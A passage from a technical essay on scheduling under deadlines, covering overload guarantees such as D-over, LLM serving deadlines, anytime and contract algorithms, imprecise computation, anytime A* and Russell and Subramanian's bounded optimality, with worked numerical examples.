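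This is a limit on guarantees, and ordinary traffic doesn't come from an opponent. It also depends on how severe the overload can get. Baruah and colleagues measure load by the work that both arrives and falls due within some interval, divided by the interval's length. If this ratio never exceeds 1, earliest-deadline-first gets everything. As soon as the ratio may exceed 1 even slightly, the limit drops to 0.385. For a maximum load b between 1 and 2, the limit p satisfies

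4(1 − (b − 1)p)³ = 27p²,

which gives about 0.30 at 150% load and 0.25 at 200%. Beyond that, it stays at 0.25.

Looser deadlines help. The quarter limit assumes that deadlines can be arbitrarily tight, as Baruah and Haritsa point out in *Scheduling for overload in real-time systems*, and their algorithm ROBUST does better when there is a limit on how tight they can be. Differences in importance make things worse. If the most valuable jobs are worth k times as much per unit of running time as the least valuable, the limit is 1/(1 + √k)², or 17% for k = 2 and 5.8% for k = 10. (The 1991 paper prints 0.028 for k = 10, which is roughly the formula's value for k = 25.)

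### An algorithm that reaches the limit

Koren and his advisor, Dennis Shasha, developed an algorithm called D-over that guarantees exactly this fraction under overload and completes every job when there is no overload. It behaves like earliest-deadline-first until a waiting job reaches its latest possible start time. D-over then adds up the value of the running job and of any interrupted jobs still scheduled to finish. It switches to the waiting job only if that job is worth more than 1 + √k times this sum, and otherwise drops the waiting job.

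When value equals running time, k is 1 and the waiting job must be worth more than twice the sum. Suppose the 1.5-unit job in the earlier example arrives just after the first 2-unit job has started. It waits until time 0.4, when it must start or miss its deadline. Its value of 1.5 is less than twice 2, so D-over drops it and completes the other four jobs.

D-over can do much better than its guarantee. In a six-job example in Koren's thesis, it earns 29 of a possible 34. Tests of an earlier algorithm, D*, show the value of a guarantee more clearly. D* guarantees completed work worth at least a fifth of the length of any overload. Baruah and colleagues compared it with a widely used heuristic by Locke, and the two performed similarly in most of their simulations. But when each burst contained one job of 100 units and ten of 5 units, D* earned 68.7% of the total value, while Locke's heuristic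 earned only 3.3%, the value of one 5-unit job per burst.

With two processors, and each job's value equal to its running time, the best possible guarantee rises to one half. Koren's algorithm for this case reserves one processor for jobs that are certain to finish and uses the other to attempt the most valuable job that would otherwise miss its deadline.

These guarantees hold only if the overload ends. In an endless overload, an opponent could keep offering ever larger jobs, and no scheduler could guarantee any fixed fraction. The guarantees also require exact running times. Koren gives an example in which the scheduler has only upper bounds. One job takes 1 unit and is due at time 1. The other takes at most 200 units and is due at time 200. If the long job takes 199 units, both fit, so a scheduler guaranteed to complete every job when possible must run the short one first. But if the long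 job takes the full 200, that scheduler completes 1 unit of work instead of 200, and it has no way to detect this before time 200.

So when running times are uncertain, no scheduler can guarantee both full value without overload and a fixed fraction of the value under overload. Koren proves a weaker guarantee for D-over that doesn't include full value without overload. If jobs may take as little as half the upper bound on their running time, and each job's value equals that bound, the guaranteed fraction falls from 25% to about 11%. The gap between actual and maximum running time is usually far wider for language models, because the operator may know only the maximum length of an answer.

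### Choosing who loses

D-over selects which jobs to abandon during an overload. An operator can also set limits beforehand with reservations, which give a task a fixed budget of processor time in every period, such as 2 ms in every 10 ms. A task that exceeds its budget has to wait for the next one or use time that no other task needs, so its overrun can't delay the others.

Mixed-criticality scheduling gives important tasks two estimates of their running time, an ordinary one and a much more cautious one. Suppose a brake controller normally needs up to 3 ms in every 10, but its cautious bound is 7 ms. A display on the same processor needs 5 ms. The two tasks ordinarily need 8 ms in total, which fits in the 10 ms available, but the cautious total is 12 ms, which doesn't. The processor runs the controller first. If the controller is still running after 3 ms, the processor suspends the display,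 and the controller finishes within its 7 ms. The operator doesn't have to buy a faster processor for a case that may never occur, but has to accept losing the display if it does.

Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, applied the idea to LLM serving on two V100 GPUs. Priority requests had a reserved number of admissions in each time window and went first in the queue. Tsai overloaded the engine by letting a deliberately miscalibrated predictor control the other admissions. In 40 runs, none of the 2,880 priority requests missed its deadline, whereas 86–94% did without the protection. By design, the scheme moved nearly all the harm to ordinary requests, and about 98% of them missed their deadlines in one protected run.

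Reserving admissions for priority requests was not enough to keep them on time; they also had to go first in the queue. In another overload test, which admitted the same requests but served them in order of arrival, 71% of the priority requests were late.

A reservation also has to fit within the engine's capacity. When Tsai reserved about 119% of it, 69% of the priority requests missed their deadlines, and their waiting time grew by 190 ms every second. With recorded bursty traffic, every admitted priority request met its deadline, but about a third were not admitted because the bursts exceeded the reserved number. The perfect score in the 40 runs is limited evidence, because each setting of the predictor had only ten runs, and ten successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

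### Networks that always do the same work

Many neural networks suit classical scheduling analysis. A fixed-size network performs the same arithmetic for every input, with no loop whose length depends on the data, so its running time should hardly vary.

*Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tested this at DIII-D, a research reactor that confines hot plasma with magnets. Its controllers use networks, some running a thousand times a second, to predict instabilities and estimate the plasma's state. The smallest network tested, with 3,000 parameters, responded within 3.6 microseconds in 99% of cycles on one processor core. An A100 GPU took 28 microseconds, because for such a small network, starting the work and copying data take longer than the arithmetic. With real-time priority, no network missed a deadline when it ran alone.

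Sharing a core changed this completely. One network, RTCAKENN, reconstructs profiles of the plasma and has to answer every millisecond. Chen and colleagues ran it for 2 seconds on an otherwise idle core, and for 20 seconds at a time alongside other programs that kept the core busy:

| Other programs on the core | Scheduling | Median response | Slowest response | Deadlines missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
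| None | Ordinary | 0.331 ms | 0.335 ms | 0 of 2,000 |
| One | Ordinary | 0.351 ms | 0.359 ms | 0 of 20,000 |
| Four | Ordinary | 5.3 s | 10.7 s | 19,935 of 20,000 |
| Four | Real-time priority | 0.308 ms | 0.343 ms | 0 of 20,000 |

The jump occurs because the network's equal share of the core falls below the 0.3 ms or so of processor time it needs per cycle. With one competitor, the share is 0.5 ms. With four, it is 0.2 ms, so the network completes only about 667 cycles a second instead of 1,000. If it works through every cycle in order, it needs 30 seconds for 20 seconds of input and ends up 10 seconds behind, close to the measured 10.7. Almost every answer is then late, as in the collapse of earliest-deadline-first scheduling.

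The GPU version still missed 18,937 deadlines, because a program on the same busy core had to start each calculation. Real-time priority fixed both versions by making the network run before all ordinary programs.

Missed deadlines caused by sharing the GPU were harder to fix. One A100 could run all the smaller networks together without missing a deadline. When the researchers added two large networks, which took 2.0 and 2.7 ms per run, the networks with a 1 ms deadline missed it in 8.8% of cycles. NVIDIA's priority settings didn't prevent this. Earliest-deadline-first scheduling assumes that tasks can be interrupted freely, but a GPU doesn't interrupt a running kernel for a more urgent one. Merging all networks that run at the same rate into one program met every deadline. But the merged program for the 1 ms networks took 0.82 ms, about four times the time available for predicting one kind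 of instability.

Moving work off the GPU could also cause missed deadlines. When Chen and colleagues moved the millisecond networks to the processor core, one of the large networks left on the GPU missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines, though it had missed none when all the networks shared the GPU. With less to do, the GPU sometimes lowered its clock speed to save power, and 104 of the misses happened at the lower speed. A worst-case time measured under heavy load may therefore be too short for light load.

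Programs can slow each other down even without sharing a processor. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) studied the DGX Spark, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. While a language model was generating text on the GPU, typical robot tasks on the CPU, such as mapping obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The model took 69–74 ms to produce each token, but the robot tasks had deadlines of 45–70 ms, so pausing the model only between tokens would be too late.

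*Ripple* pauses it between layers of the network instead. The amount of memory each layer reads is known in advance, and the scheduler converts the spare time of each robot task into a limit on how much the GPU may read. *Ripple* was the only method in the comparison that consistently kept missed robot deadlines within a target of 2% and also met the deadlines of a second model on the GPU, one that interprets camera images. The 2% target is statistical, so meeting it would not satisfy a hard deadline, although an obstacle detector may tolerate an occasional miss.

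### Response times for language models

Response-time analysis can still work for language models, whose answers vary in length, if the operator limits answer length and the number of requests in a batch.

Tsai's engine ran four requests at a time and limited answers to about 16 tokens, which kept the service time below about 660 ms. Suppose such an engine reserves four admissions per time window, and four priority requests arrive just after four ordinary ones have started. They wait at most 660 ms and run for at most 660 ms, so they finish within 1,320 ms. But four priority requests may arrive at the end of one window and four more at the beginning of the next. The last of these eight may take 1,980 ms, which would miss the 1,856 ms deadline Tsai used in one test. A valid bound must cover this case and any older priority requests still in the queue.

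In 2026, Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi published Chronos, a response-time analysis for language model serving, in *Frontiers in Computer Science*. Tsai notes that Chronos leaves multi-machine systems to future work.

Planning for the worst case wastes more time when answers can run longer. In the vLLM tests by Nie and colleagues, answers averaged 805 tokens and ran up to 1,600, and a typical step took 37 ms. Decoding alone would take about 30 seconds for an average answer and 60 for the longest. An operator who reserved 60 seconds for every answer would leave about half of that time unused. If the limit were 16,000 tokens and the average stayed the same, about 95% of the reserved time would go unused.

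One way around this is to let the deadline grow with the answer. *VelServe* (2026), a paper on scheduling LLM requests, includes a test in which the first token is due after a fixed time, and the last token is due at that time plus 150 ms for each additional token. A 400-token answer thus gets almost a minute more than a one-token answer, and the scheduler doesn't need the length beforehand. By this measure, on a mixed workload with Qwen3-8B, vLLM's goodput was 0.10 requests a second, compared with 1.06 for the best existing scheduler tested and at least 2.00 for VelServe. The choice of scheduler can evidently matter a great deal, but these measurements don't guarantee similar results on other workloads.

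First-token deadlines are also hard to schedule when prompts share a beginning, such as the same long document, because prefix caching makes a request's running time depend on which requests came before it. Suppose reading a document takes 3 seconds, answering from a cached one takes almost no time, and the cache has room for only one document. Two requests about document X need their first tokens by 3 and 7 seconds, and one about document Y needs its first token by 6.5 seconds. Earliest-deadline-first reads X, then Y, then X again, so the last request gets its first token at 9 seconds, 2 seconds late. Serving both X requests before Y would have met all three deadlines. The swap argument fails here because swapping two requests changes how long they take.

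Dexter, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Query Scheduling with Prefix Reuse and Latency Constraints*, prove that scheduling requests with shared beginnings and first-token deadlines is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of requests, so an engine can't rely on a fast, exact test of whether a given set of such requests can all meet their deadlines. Good approximate methods are still possible. Their own algorithm, k-LPM, balances cache reuse against fairness to requests that would otherwise keep waiting. They prove that it improves first-token times under a statistical model of traffic, and in their tests it significantly shortened the slowest 1% of first-token times.

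### What machine-checked proofs cover

Researchers have found errors in several published proofs about deadlines. Prosa is a library of definitions and proofs about real-time scheduling for Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. It covers a core subset of the theory, including response-time bounds for several kinds of scheduler, according to *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The tool POET calculates response-time bounds and produces a checkable certificate for each one. Other researchers have connected Prosa to proofs about C code, which extends the guarantee to the implementation of a scheduler that runs without interrupts.

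These proofs take a lot of work. Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat (2026) mention in *PROVE-RT* that a tool for checking message deadlines on CAN, a network used in cars, needed 18,852 lines of Rocq in addition to the Prosa proofs it reused. Even a simple change to the model can break existing proofs, which can then take dozens of hours to repair.

AI is reducing this effort. PROVE-RT, which uses language models to turn published analyses into Prosa scripts, succeeded on 44.7% of its test set. ProsaBuddy, a system of AI agents, has proved scheduling lemmas whose proofs take hundreds of steps. Rocq checks that such a proof is correct, but a person still has to check that the theorem describes the intended system.

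In Prosa, a job's running time is an input to the theorem. Liu and colleagues' example defines a running time for each job and assumes that no job ever receives more processor time than that. An engineer could enter the 186 ms from the driving coach and obtain a valid proof that every deadline will be met, but the proof would no longer apply the first time the model took 187 ms.

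## Anytime algorithms: reasoning that can be stopped early

Proving that a program will meet its deadline requires an upper limit on its running time, and for many reasoning programs a safe limit is far longer than a typical run. Another approach is to write the program so that it always has an answer ready, and to let the deadline determine how good that answer is. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) named such programs anytime algorithms.

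Their example is a robot that has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. A program with a fixed running time would be too slow when objects are close together and would leave time unused when they are far apart.

Dean and Boddy list three properties of an anytime algorithm. A scheduler can suspend and resume it with negligible overhead, it returns some answer whenever it stops, and its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. They call the curve of answer quality against computing time a performance profile.

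Suppose the robot is right 50% of the time after one second of analysis, 70% after two, 80% after three and 85% after four. If four objects are all due in four seconds, spending one second on each gives two correct answers on average, while spending all four on one object gives 0.85 correct answers. Dean and Boddy's scheduler finds the better division by giving each small slice of time to the object that would gain most from it. When deadlines differ, it plans backwards from the last one. Dean and Boddy show that if every profile has diminishing returns, small enough slices bring the result arbitrarily close to the optimum. If each analysis is worthless until it is complete, the scheduler has to choose which ones to finish, which is a harder problem.

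Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* had proposed much the same idea for medical diagnosis. Horvitz objected that complexity theory usually treats an unfinished computation as worthless, and argued that an answer's value should instead rise continuously with the computation spent on it, reaching the ideal value at the end. Horvitz used "graceful degradation" to mean the corresponding continuous loss of value as resources shrink. Producing usable partial results takes extra work, so such methods are typically slower to reach the complete answer.

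*Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper) presents an inference method of this kind, which computes upper and lower limits on a probability and narrows them as it runs. As a simplified example, suppose a diagnosis splits into three cases with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the first case, the patient has the disease with probability 0.9. This contributes 0.54 to the total, and the other two cases can add anything from 0 to 0.4, so the answer lies between 0.54 and 0.94. If the probability of disease in the second case is 0.2, the limits narrow to 0.60 and 0.70. A physician who would treat at any probability above 0.5 could have stopped the computation after the first case.

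### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

All of these algorithms are interruptible, meaning they need no warning of when they will have to stop. A contract algorithm has to know its running time in advance, and may return nothing useful if it stops sooner. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of approximation by dynamic programming, which fills in a table of partial results. More time allows a better approximation, but a table with important entries missing may be useless. Contract algorithms are often easier to write, so a general way of making them interruptible would be convenient.

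Russell and Zilberstein found one in 1991. Run the algorithm with a contract of 1 second, then again from scratch with 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. When the interruption comes, return the answer from the longest contract that has finished. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends, because the engine has spent the time and has nothing to show for it:

| Contract in progress | Would end at | Longest finished contract | Time spent ÷ finished contract |
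| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 3 s | 1 s | 3 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 2 s | 3.5 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 4 s | 3.75 |
| 16 s | 31 s | 8 s | 3.875 |
| 2^k s | 2^(k+1) − 1 s | 2^(k−1) s | 4 − 1/2^(k−1) |

The ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it. Researchers call its upper limit the acceleration ratio, because a processor four times as fast would make up for the loss. The ratio measures computing time, so how much worse the answer is depends on the performance profile.

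Doubling the length of each successive contract is the best steady rate of growth. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) notes that if each contract is *a* times as long as the one before, the ratio is a²/(a − 1). This is 4 when contracts double, and 4.5 when they triple or grow by half each time.

Irregular sequences can't beat 4 either. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved this in 1999, and Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, extended the result to any number of processors. For one processor, the argument is short. Let H(k) be the total time spent by the end of contract *k*, and suppose a schedule guarantees a ratio of R. Just before contract k + 1 ends, the longest finished contract is number *k*, with length H(k) − H(k − 1). The guarantee therefore requires

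H(k + 1) ≤ R × (H(k) − H(k − 1)).

Let p = H(k)/H(k − 1), the factor by which the total time grew during contract *k*. Dividing by H(k) shows that the next growth factor can be at most R(1 − 1/p). With R = 4, a factor of 2 allows another factor of 2, so doubling can continue forever. With R = 3.9, a factor of 2 limits the next factor to 1.95, and the limit then falls to 1.90 and 1.85. By the ninth step it is 0.94, so the total time would have to shrink, which is impossible. For any R below 4, R(1 − 1/p) is less than p for every p, so every such schedule fails the same way.

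A ratio of four is therefore optimal for the worst-case interruption on one processor when each run starts from scratch. An algorithm that reuses work from earlier runs may do better. The guarantee holds only once the first contract has finished. If the interruption can come arbitrarily early, no schedule has a bounded ratio, as *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out.

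A forecast of when the interruption will come can halve the ratio. If the engine expects it at 100 seconds, it can scale the doubling schedule so that a contract of about 50 seconds ends at that moment. But if the interruption comes at 99 seconds, that contract is unfinished, and the engine has only the result of the previous one, which ran for about 25 seconds. Angelopoulos and Kamali propose leaving a margin. If the engine schedules a 45-second contract to end at 90 seconds, it has that result for any interruption between 90 and 100 seconds, and the ratio at 100 is 2.2. They prove that some compromise between the ratio under a correct forecast and tolerance of forecast errors is unavoidable.

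More processors reduce the ratio, to about 2.6 for two and 1.9 for four. More problems increase it. If one processor works on several problems and may have to answer any one of them when interrupted, the ratio is 6.75 for two problems and 28.5 for ten, by a formula that López-Ortiz and colleagues proved optimal. These ratios are relative to an algorithm given the interruption time and the problem in advance. An engine with many requests in progress is closer to the case of several problems than to that of a single problem.

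### Dividing time between modules

Many systems chain several anytime algorithms together, and Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveys the control problems that result. Suppose the conveyor robot must recognize an object and then plan how to grasp it, with these chances of success:

| Computing time | Recognition | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 0.50 | 0.20 |
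| 2 s | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 s | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 s | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 s | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 6 s | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the robot needs both steps to succeed and their errors are independent, the overall chance is the product of the two. With six seconds in total and whole seconds only, there are five ways to divide the time:

| Recognition | Planning | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 5 s | 0.43 |
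| 2 s | 4 s | 0.53 |
| 3 s | 3 s | 0.48 |
| 4 s | 2 s | 0.34 |
| 5 s | 1 s | 0.18 |

With six seconds in total, the best division is two for recognition and four for planning. With four seconds it is one and three, for an overall chance of 0.30, and with eight seconds it is three and five, for 0.68. An engineer can work out the best division for every total beforehand and store the results. These results form a performance profile for the two modules together, which the engineer can combine with a third module's profile in the same way.

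The combined program is a contract algorithm even though both of its parts are interruptible. It should switch from recognition to planning after one second if the total time is four seconds, and after three seconds if the total is eight, so the total must be known at the start. If it isn't, the doubling schedule makes the program interruptible again, but the program may then need up to four times as long to reach the same quality of result.

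Multiplying the two columns is also valid only if planning takes the same time regardless of the recognition result. Feng and Liu (1997), in *Algorithms for Scheduling Real-Time Tasks with Input Error and End-to-End Deadlines*, study chains in which rough input can make later steps longer. Suppose planning takes twice as long when the label has only a 50% chance of being right. If recognition gets one of the four seconds and planning gets three, those three seconds are equivalent to only 1.5, and the overall chance falls from 0.30 to about 0.15. Giving each step two seconds is then better, at 0.28. The engineer therefore needs a separate planning profile for each level of input quality.

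### Deciding when to stop

Even without a fixed deadline, delay usually makes an answer less valuable. *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, plots an example in which the quality of the best action found rises with time while a penalty for delay grows steadily. The agent does best to act after about 2.5 time units, when quality exceeds the penalty by the most. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it would have done better to act on its first guess.

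An engine can use the profile to choose the best stopping time in advance, but the profile is an average, and a particular problem may be easier or harder. A monitor instead checks the answer during the run. Suppose each second of delay is as bad for the robot as a 0.07 drop in its chance of a good plan. According to the profile, the fifth second of planning raises that chance by 0.10 and the sixth by only 0.05, so the robot should stop after five. But if the monitor finds after three seconds that the plan is already as good as plans usually are after five, the robot should act at once.

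This works only if the program can assess the quality of its answer, which also takes time. A route planner can add up the length of its route, but an image classifier can't check whether its label is right and has to rely on an estimate.

Quality typically improves in jumps, which can cause a monitor that looks only one step ahead to stop too early. If the next two seconds will probably bring no improvement and the third will raise quality from 0.5 to 0.9, such a monitor stops immediately, although waiting would have gained 0.40 in quality and lost only 0.21 to the delay. The theory of bounded rationality addresses how far ahead a program should look and how long it should spend deciding.

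### Mandatory and optional parts

Real-time scheduling researchers developed a similar idea called imprecise computation. *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results* (Liu, Lin and Natarajan) describes a system called Concord, in which a supervisor records a task's intermediate results along with measures of their error. If the scheduler ends the task early, the caller receives the latest recorded result and decides whether it is good enough.

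Their example program uses Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within about 0.000002 of the true value. If the deadline comes during the third round, the caller gets 1.4167.

Each task needs a minimum running time to produce an acceptable result. *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results* calls the work up to that point the mandatory part and the rest the optional part. The scheduler may cut off the optional part at any time, but an unfinished mandatory part counts as a missed deadline.

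Liu and colleagues give every mandatory part priority over every optional one. Suppose one task needs 6 ms of processor time every 10 ms and another needs 12 ms every 20 ms. Together they need 120% of the processor, so they can't both finish. If half of each task is mandatory, the mandatory parts need only 60%. A classical theorem guarantees that two repeating tasks meet all their deadlines if they use at most 82.8% of the processor and the more frequent one has priority. (For many tasks, the limit falls to 69.3%.) The mandatory parts are below this limit, so both tasks produce an acceptable result every time, and the remaining 40% of the processor can do two-thirds of the optional work.

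The best way to divide the leftover time depends on how quickly errors shrink. Liu and colleagues show that if each task's error falls at a constant rate as it runs, and all tasks are equally important, the scheduler minimizes the average error by favouring the optional parts of the tasks that use the smallest share of the processor. Many iterative methods improve fastest at the beginning, and for these Liu and colleagues suggest always running the task that has had the least time so far.

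In some applications the scheduler can't keep skipping the optional part. An occasional blurred frame does little harm in a video, but a radar tracker that uses rough positions for several rounds must eventually compute an exact one. In one example, an exact position is due every 30 seconds, and the whole task is mandatory each time.

The guarantee assumes that the scheduler knows the workload in advance. In *Competitive on-line scheduling of imprecise computations*, Baruah and Hickey prove that when tasks arrive unannounced, a scheduler may do arbitrarily worse than one with full foresight. For ordinary tasks whose value equals their running time, the best possible guarantee is a quarter of the value obtained with full foresight. They do prove a guarantee for tasks whose optional work is equally valuable per unit of time, subject to a condition on whether all the mandatory parts can be completed.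 Optional work therefore doesn't by itself protect an engine from a bad sequence of arrivals.

### Anytime A*

A* is a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a network. It keeps a list, called the frontier, of places it has reached but not yet explored further. For each place n, it adds the cost g(n) of the best known route from the start to an estimate h(n) of the cost still to come. The estimate must never be too high. Straight-line distance is a common choice, since no road can be shorter. A* always explores the place with the smallest total,

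f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

and the first route it settles on is the cheapest. On a large map, it may have to explore a great many places before it has any route at all.

Anytime versions begin by multiplying h(n) by a weight greater than 1, such as 2, which makes the search favour places that seem close to the goal. It usually finds a route sooner this way, though perhaps not the best one, and then keeps searching for better routes.

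At any moment, the search can also calculate how far its current route might be from the best. A cheaper route that it hasn't found yet must pass through some place on the frontier, and must cost at least f(n) for that place, computed without the weight. If the current route costs c, then

cost above the best route ≤ c − (smallest f on the frontier).

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through A, which is 1 minute away and 6 minutes from the goal, or through B, which is 3 minutes away and 3 minutes from the goal. The search estimates the remaining time as 1 minute from A and 3 from B. With a weight of 2 on these estimates, the totals are 1 + 2 = 3 for A and 3 + 6 = 9 for B, so the search explores A first and finds a 7-minute route. B is still on the frontier with an unweighted total of 6, so the robot can set off now on a route at most 1 minute longer than necessary. If there is more time,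 the search explores B, finds the 6-minute route and stops, because nothing on the frontier could lead to a faster one.

Running the search several times with smaller and smaller weights is simple but repeats a lot of work. A version called ARA* keeps the results of earlier rounds. After a round with weight w, its route is at most w times as long as the shortest one.

These limits hold for the particular problem being solved, unlike a performance profile. Their usefulness depends on the estimates. If the estimate from B had been 0 instead of 3, the search could only have concluded that its first route was at most 4 minutes too long, though it was actually 1 minute too long. The search must also store the frontier, and on a large problem it may run out of memory before it runs out of time.

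### First answers, hard inputs and a busy machine

An anytime algorithm may have nothing useful to return for a long time. In Dean and Boddy's formal model, a program that isn't ready returns a null reaction, which has no value. Anytime A* has no route until it first reaches the goal, and a language model stopped partway through its reasoning may not have reached a conclusion. Horvitz suggests that under severe time pressure, a stored default may be more useful than a computed answer.

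An engineer who promises a useful answer by a set time has to prove an upper limit on the running time of the mandatory part. This may be easier than proving one for the whole program, but it is the same kind of problem. *Supporting Deliberative Real-Time AI Systems* (Chu, 2013) uses tasks with a prologue, an optional part and an epilogue. The engineer also has to reserve time for the epilogue, because a robot that stops planning at the last moment still needs time to turn its plan into motor commands.

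More time also does not help every input. If the diagnosis in the earlier example split into a thousand equally likely cases instead of three, examining ten of them would still leave the limits 0.99 apart. An algorithm can keep its answers from getting worse by storing the best one so far, but only if it can tell which of two answers is better.

The third difficulty is that performance profiles use processor time, while deadlines use clock time. Dean and Boddy assume one processor dedicated to deliberation. If the robot's recognition program has to share its processor equally with four others, it gets only one second of computing in five seconds of clock time, and its chance of being right is 50% instead of 88%. The program that stops the computation also needs processor time, so on a busy core the stop signal may come late, like the GPU launches in the fusion-reactor tests.

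*Imprecise computations* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 1994) presents the technique as a way to handle transient overload. Dropping optional work raises an engine's capacity, but only until no optional work is left. If a full answer takes 1 second and an acceptable one takes 0.1 seconds, the engine can go from 1 request a second to 10. Above that rate, it must turn some requests away to keep its answers on time, even if every answer is the shortest acceptable one.

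## Bounded rationality: deciding how long to think

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment, but a reasoning engine needs a controller to decide when to stop and which computation to run until then. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a controller could make these decisions by treating each computation as an action whose benefit is weighed against the time it takes.

### The value of a computation

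Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which takes 10 minutes, or route B, which takes either 7 or 15 minutes with equal probability. B averages 11 minutes, so a robot that had to leave now would take A. By simulating the traffic for 30 seconds, it can find out how long B will take. Half the time the answer is 7 minutes, and the robot switches to B and saves 3 minutes. The other half, it takes A as it would have done anyway. The average saving is 1.5 minutes and the delay is 0.5 minutes, so the simulation is worth 1 minute. In general,

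value of computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − value of the action that would be chosen now − cost of the delay.

If the simulation took two minutes, its value would be −0.5 minutes and the robot should leave at once. The value would also be negative if B took either 10.5 or 11.5 minutes, because the robot would take A whatever it learned about B. A computation is worth running only if it might change the action, or lead to another computation that might.

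The controller runs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and chooses again. When no remaining computation has a positive value, the robot sets off. Schut and Wooldridge (2002) call this discrete deliberation scheduling in their survey of such methods, *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*.

To calculate the exact value of a computation, the controller would have to consider everything the engine might compute later. Russell and Wefald's approximation values each computation as if the robot would act immediately afterwards. This is much quicker, but the controller may stop too early, like a monitor that looks only one step ahead. Suppose B consists of two stretches, each taking 4 or 9 minutes with equal probability, and simulating one stretch takes 12 seconds. One good result lowers B's expected time to 4 + 6.5 = 10.5 minutes, which is still worse than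 A, so neither simulation seems worth running by itself. But a quarter of the time both stretches are fast and B takes 8 minutes. A controller that simulates the second stretch only after a good result for the first spends 18 seconds simulating and saves 30 seconds, on average.

The controller could also consider pairs of computations, but 20 computations form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

### The regress

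Estimating the value of a computation also takes time. In the last example, the two simulations gain 12 seconds on average, so a controller that needs 20 seconds to discover this would do better to skip the estimate. It could first estimate whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes time too, and so on without end.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximizing expected utility while taking into account the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, find this difficulty in Good's standard. They interpret it as requiring a chess program with a time limit to examine exactly those positions that lead it to the best move it could find in time, and choosing those positions may be harder than choosing the move.

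Practical chess programs avoid the regress with simple rules, such as a limit on how many moves to look ahead. The programmer chooses the rule beforehand, and applying it takes almost no time. Such a rule may waste effort in one position but still work well over thousands of games. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program rather than the best deliberation in each situation.

### The best program for a given machine

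Their definition needs a program *l*, a machine *M* and an environment *E*. In each time step, the machine runs a limited number of the program's instructions, using the latest observation and whatever the program has stored. It then outputs an action, which may be to do nothing while the computation continues. The environment changes in response to the action and supplies the next observation. A utility function gives the whole resulting history a score, V(*l*, *M*, *E*). If several environments are possible, V is the average score, weighted by their probabilities. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher V:

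l_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*) over all programs *l* that *M* can run.

The environment keeps changing while the program computes. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but takes 10^50 times as long as allowed loses every game on time. Time spent choosing computations counts in the same way, which is how the definition avoids the regress.

A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best average result in chess tournaments. The definition moves the hard problem from the engine to its designer, who has to find that program, and V does not count the time this takes.

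### Sequences of decision procedures

Russell and Subramanian find the best program for a very simple kind of engine. Their example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. It has several decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes, each with a known running time and a known probability of reading the postcode correctly. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out, the machine acts on the result of the most accurate procedure that has finished.

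If the deadline is known in advance, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total loss from delay.

A random deadline can make it worthwhile to run more than one. Suppose the next letter may arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, all equally likely, and its arrival forces the machine to act on the current one. A fast procedure takes 2 seconds and is right 20% of the time, a medium one takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time. If the machine runs the fast procedure and then the medium one, they finish at 2 and 7 seconds. There is a 50% chance that the next letter arrives between those times and a 30%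 chance that it arrives later, so the machine reads the postcode correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The possible lists compare as follows:

| Procedures, in order | Finish times | Probability of a correct reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 2 s | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 s | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 s | 0.21 |
| Fast, medium | 2 s, 7 s | 0.25 |
| Fast, slow | 2 s, 9 s | 0.21 |
| Medium, slow | 5 s, 12 s | 0.25 |
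| Fast, medium, slow | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.25 |

In this example the fast procedure adds nothing, because it delays the medium one. If the fast procedure were right 30% of the time, running it first would raise the probability to 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the medium procedure alone.

With many procedures, the designer can't compare every list. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal list runs its procedures in increasing order of both quality and running time, which rules out most lists. They then build up the best one step by step. Adding a procedure to the end of a list raises its value by

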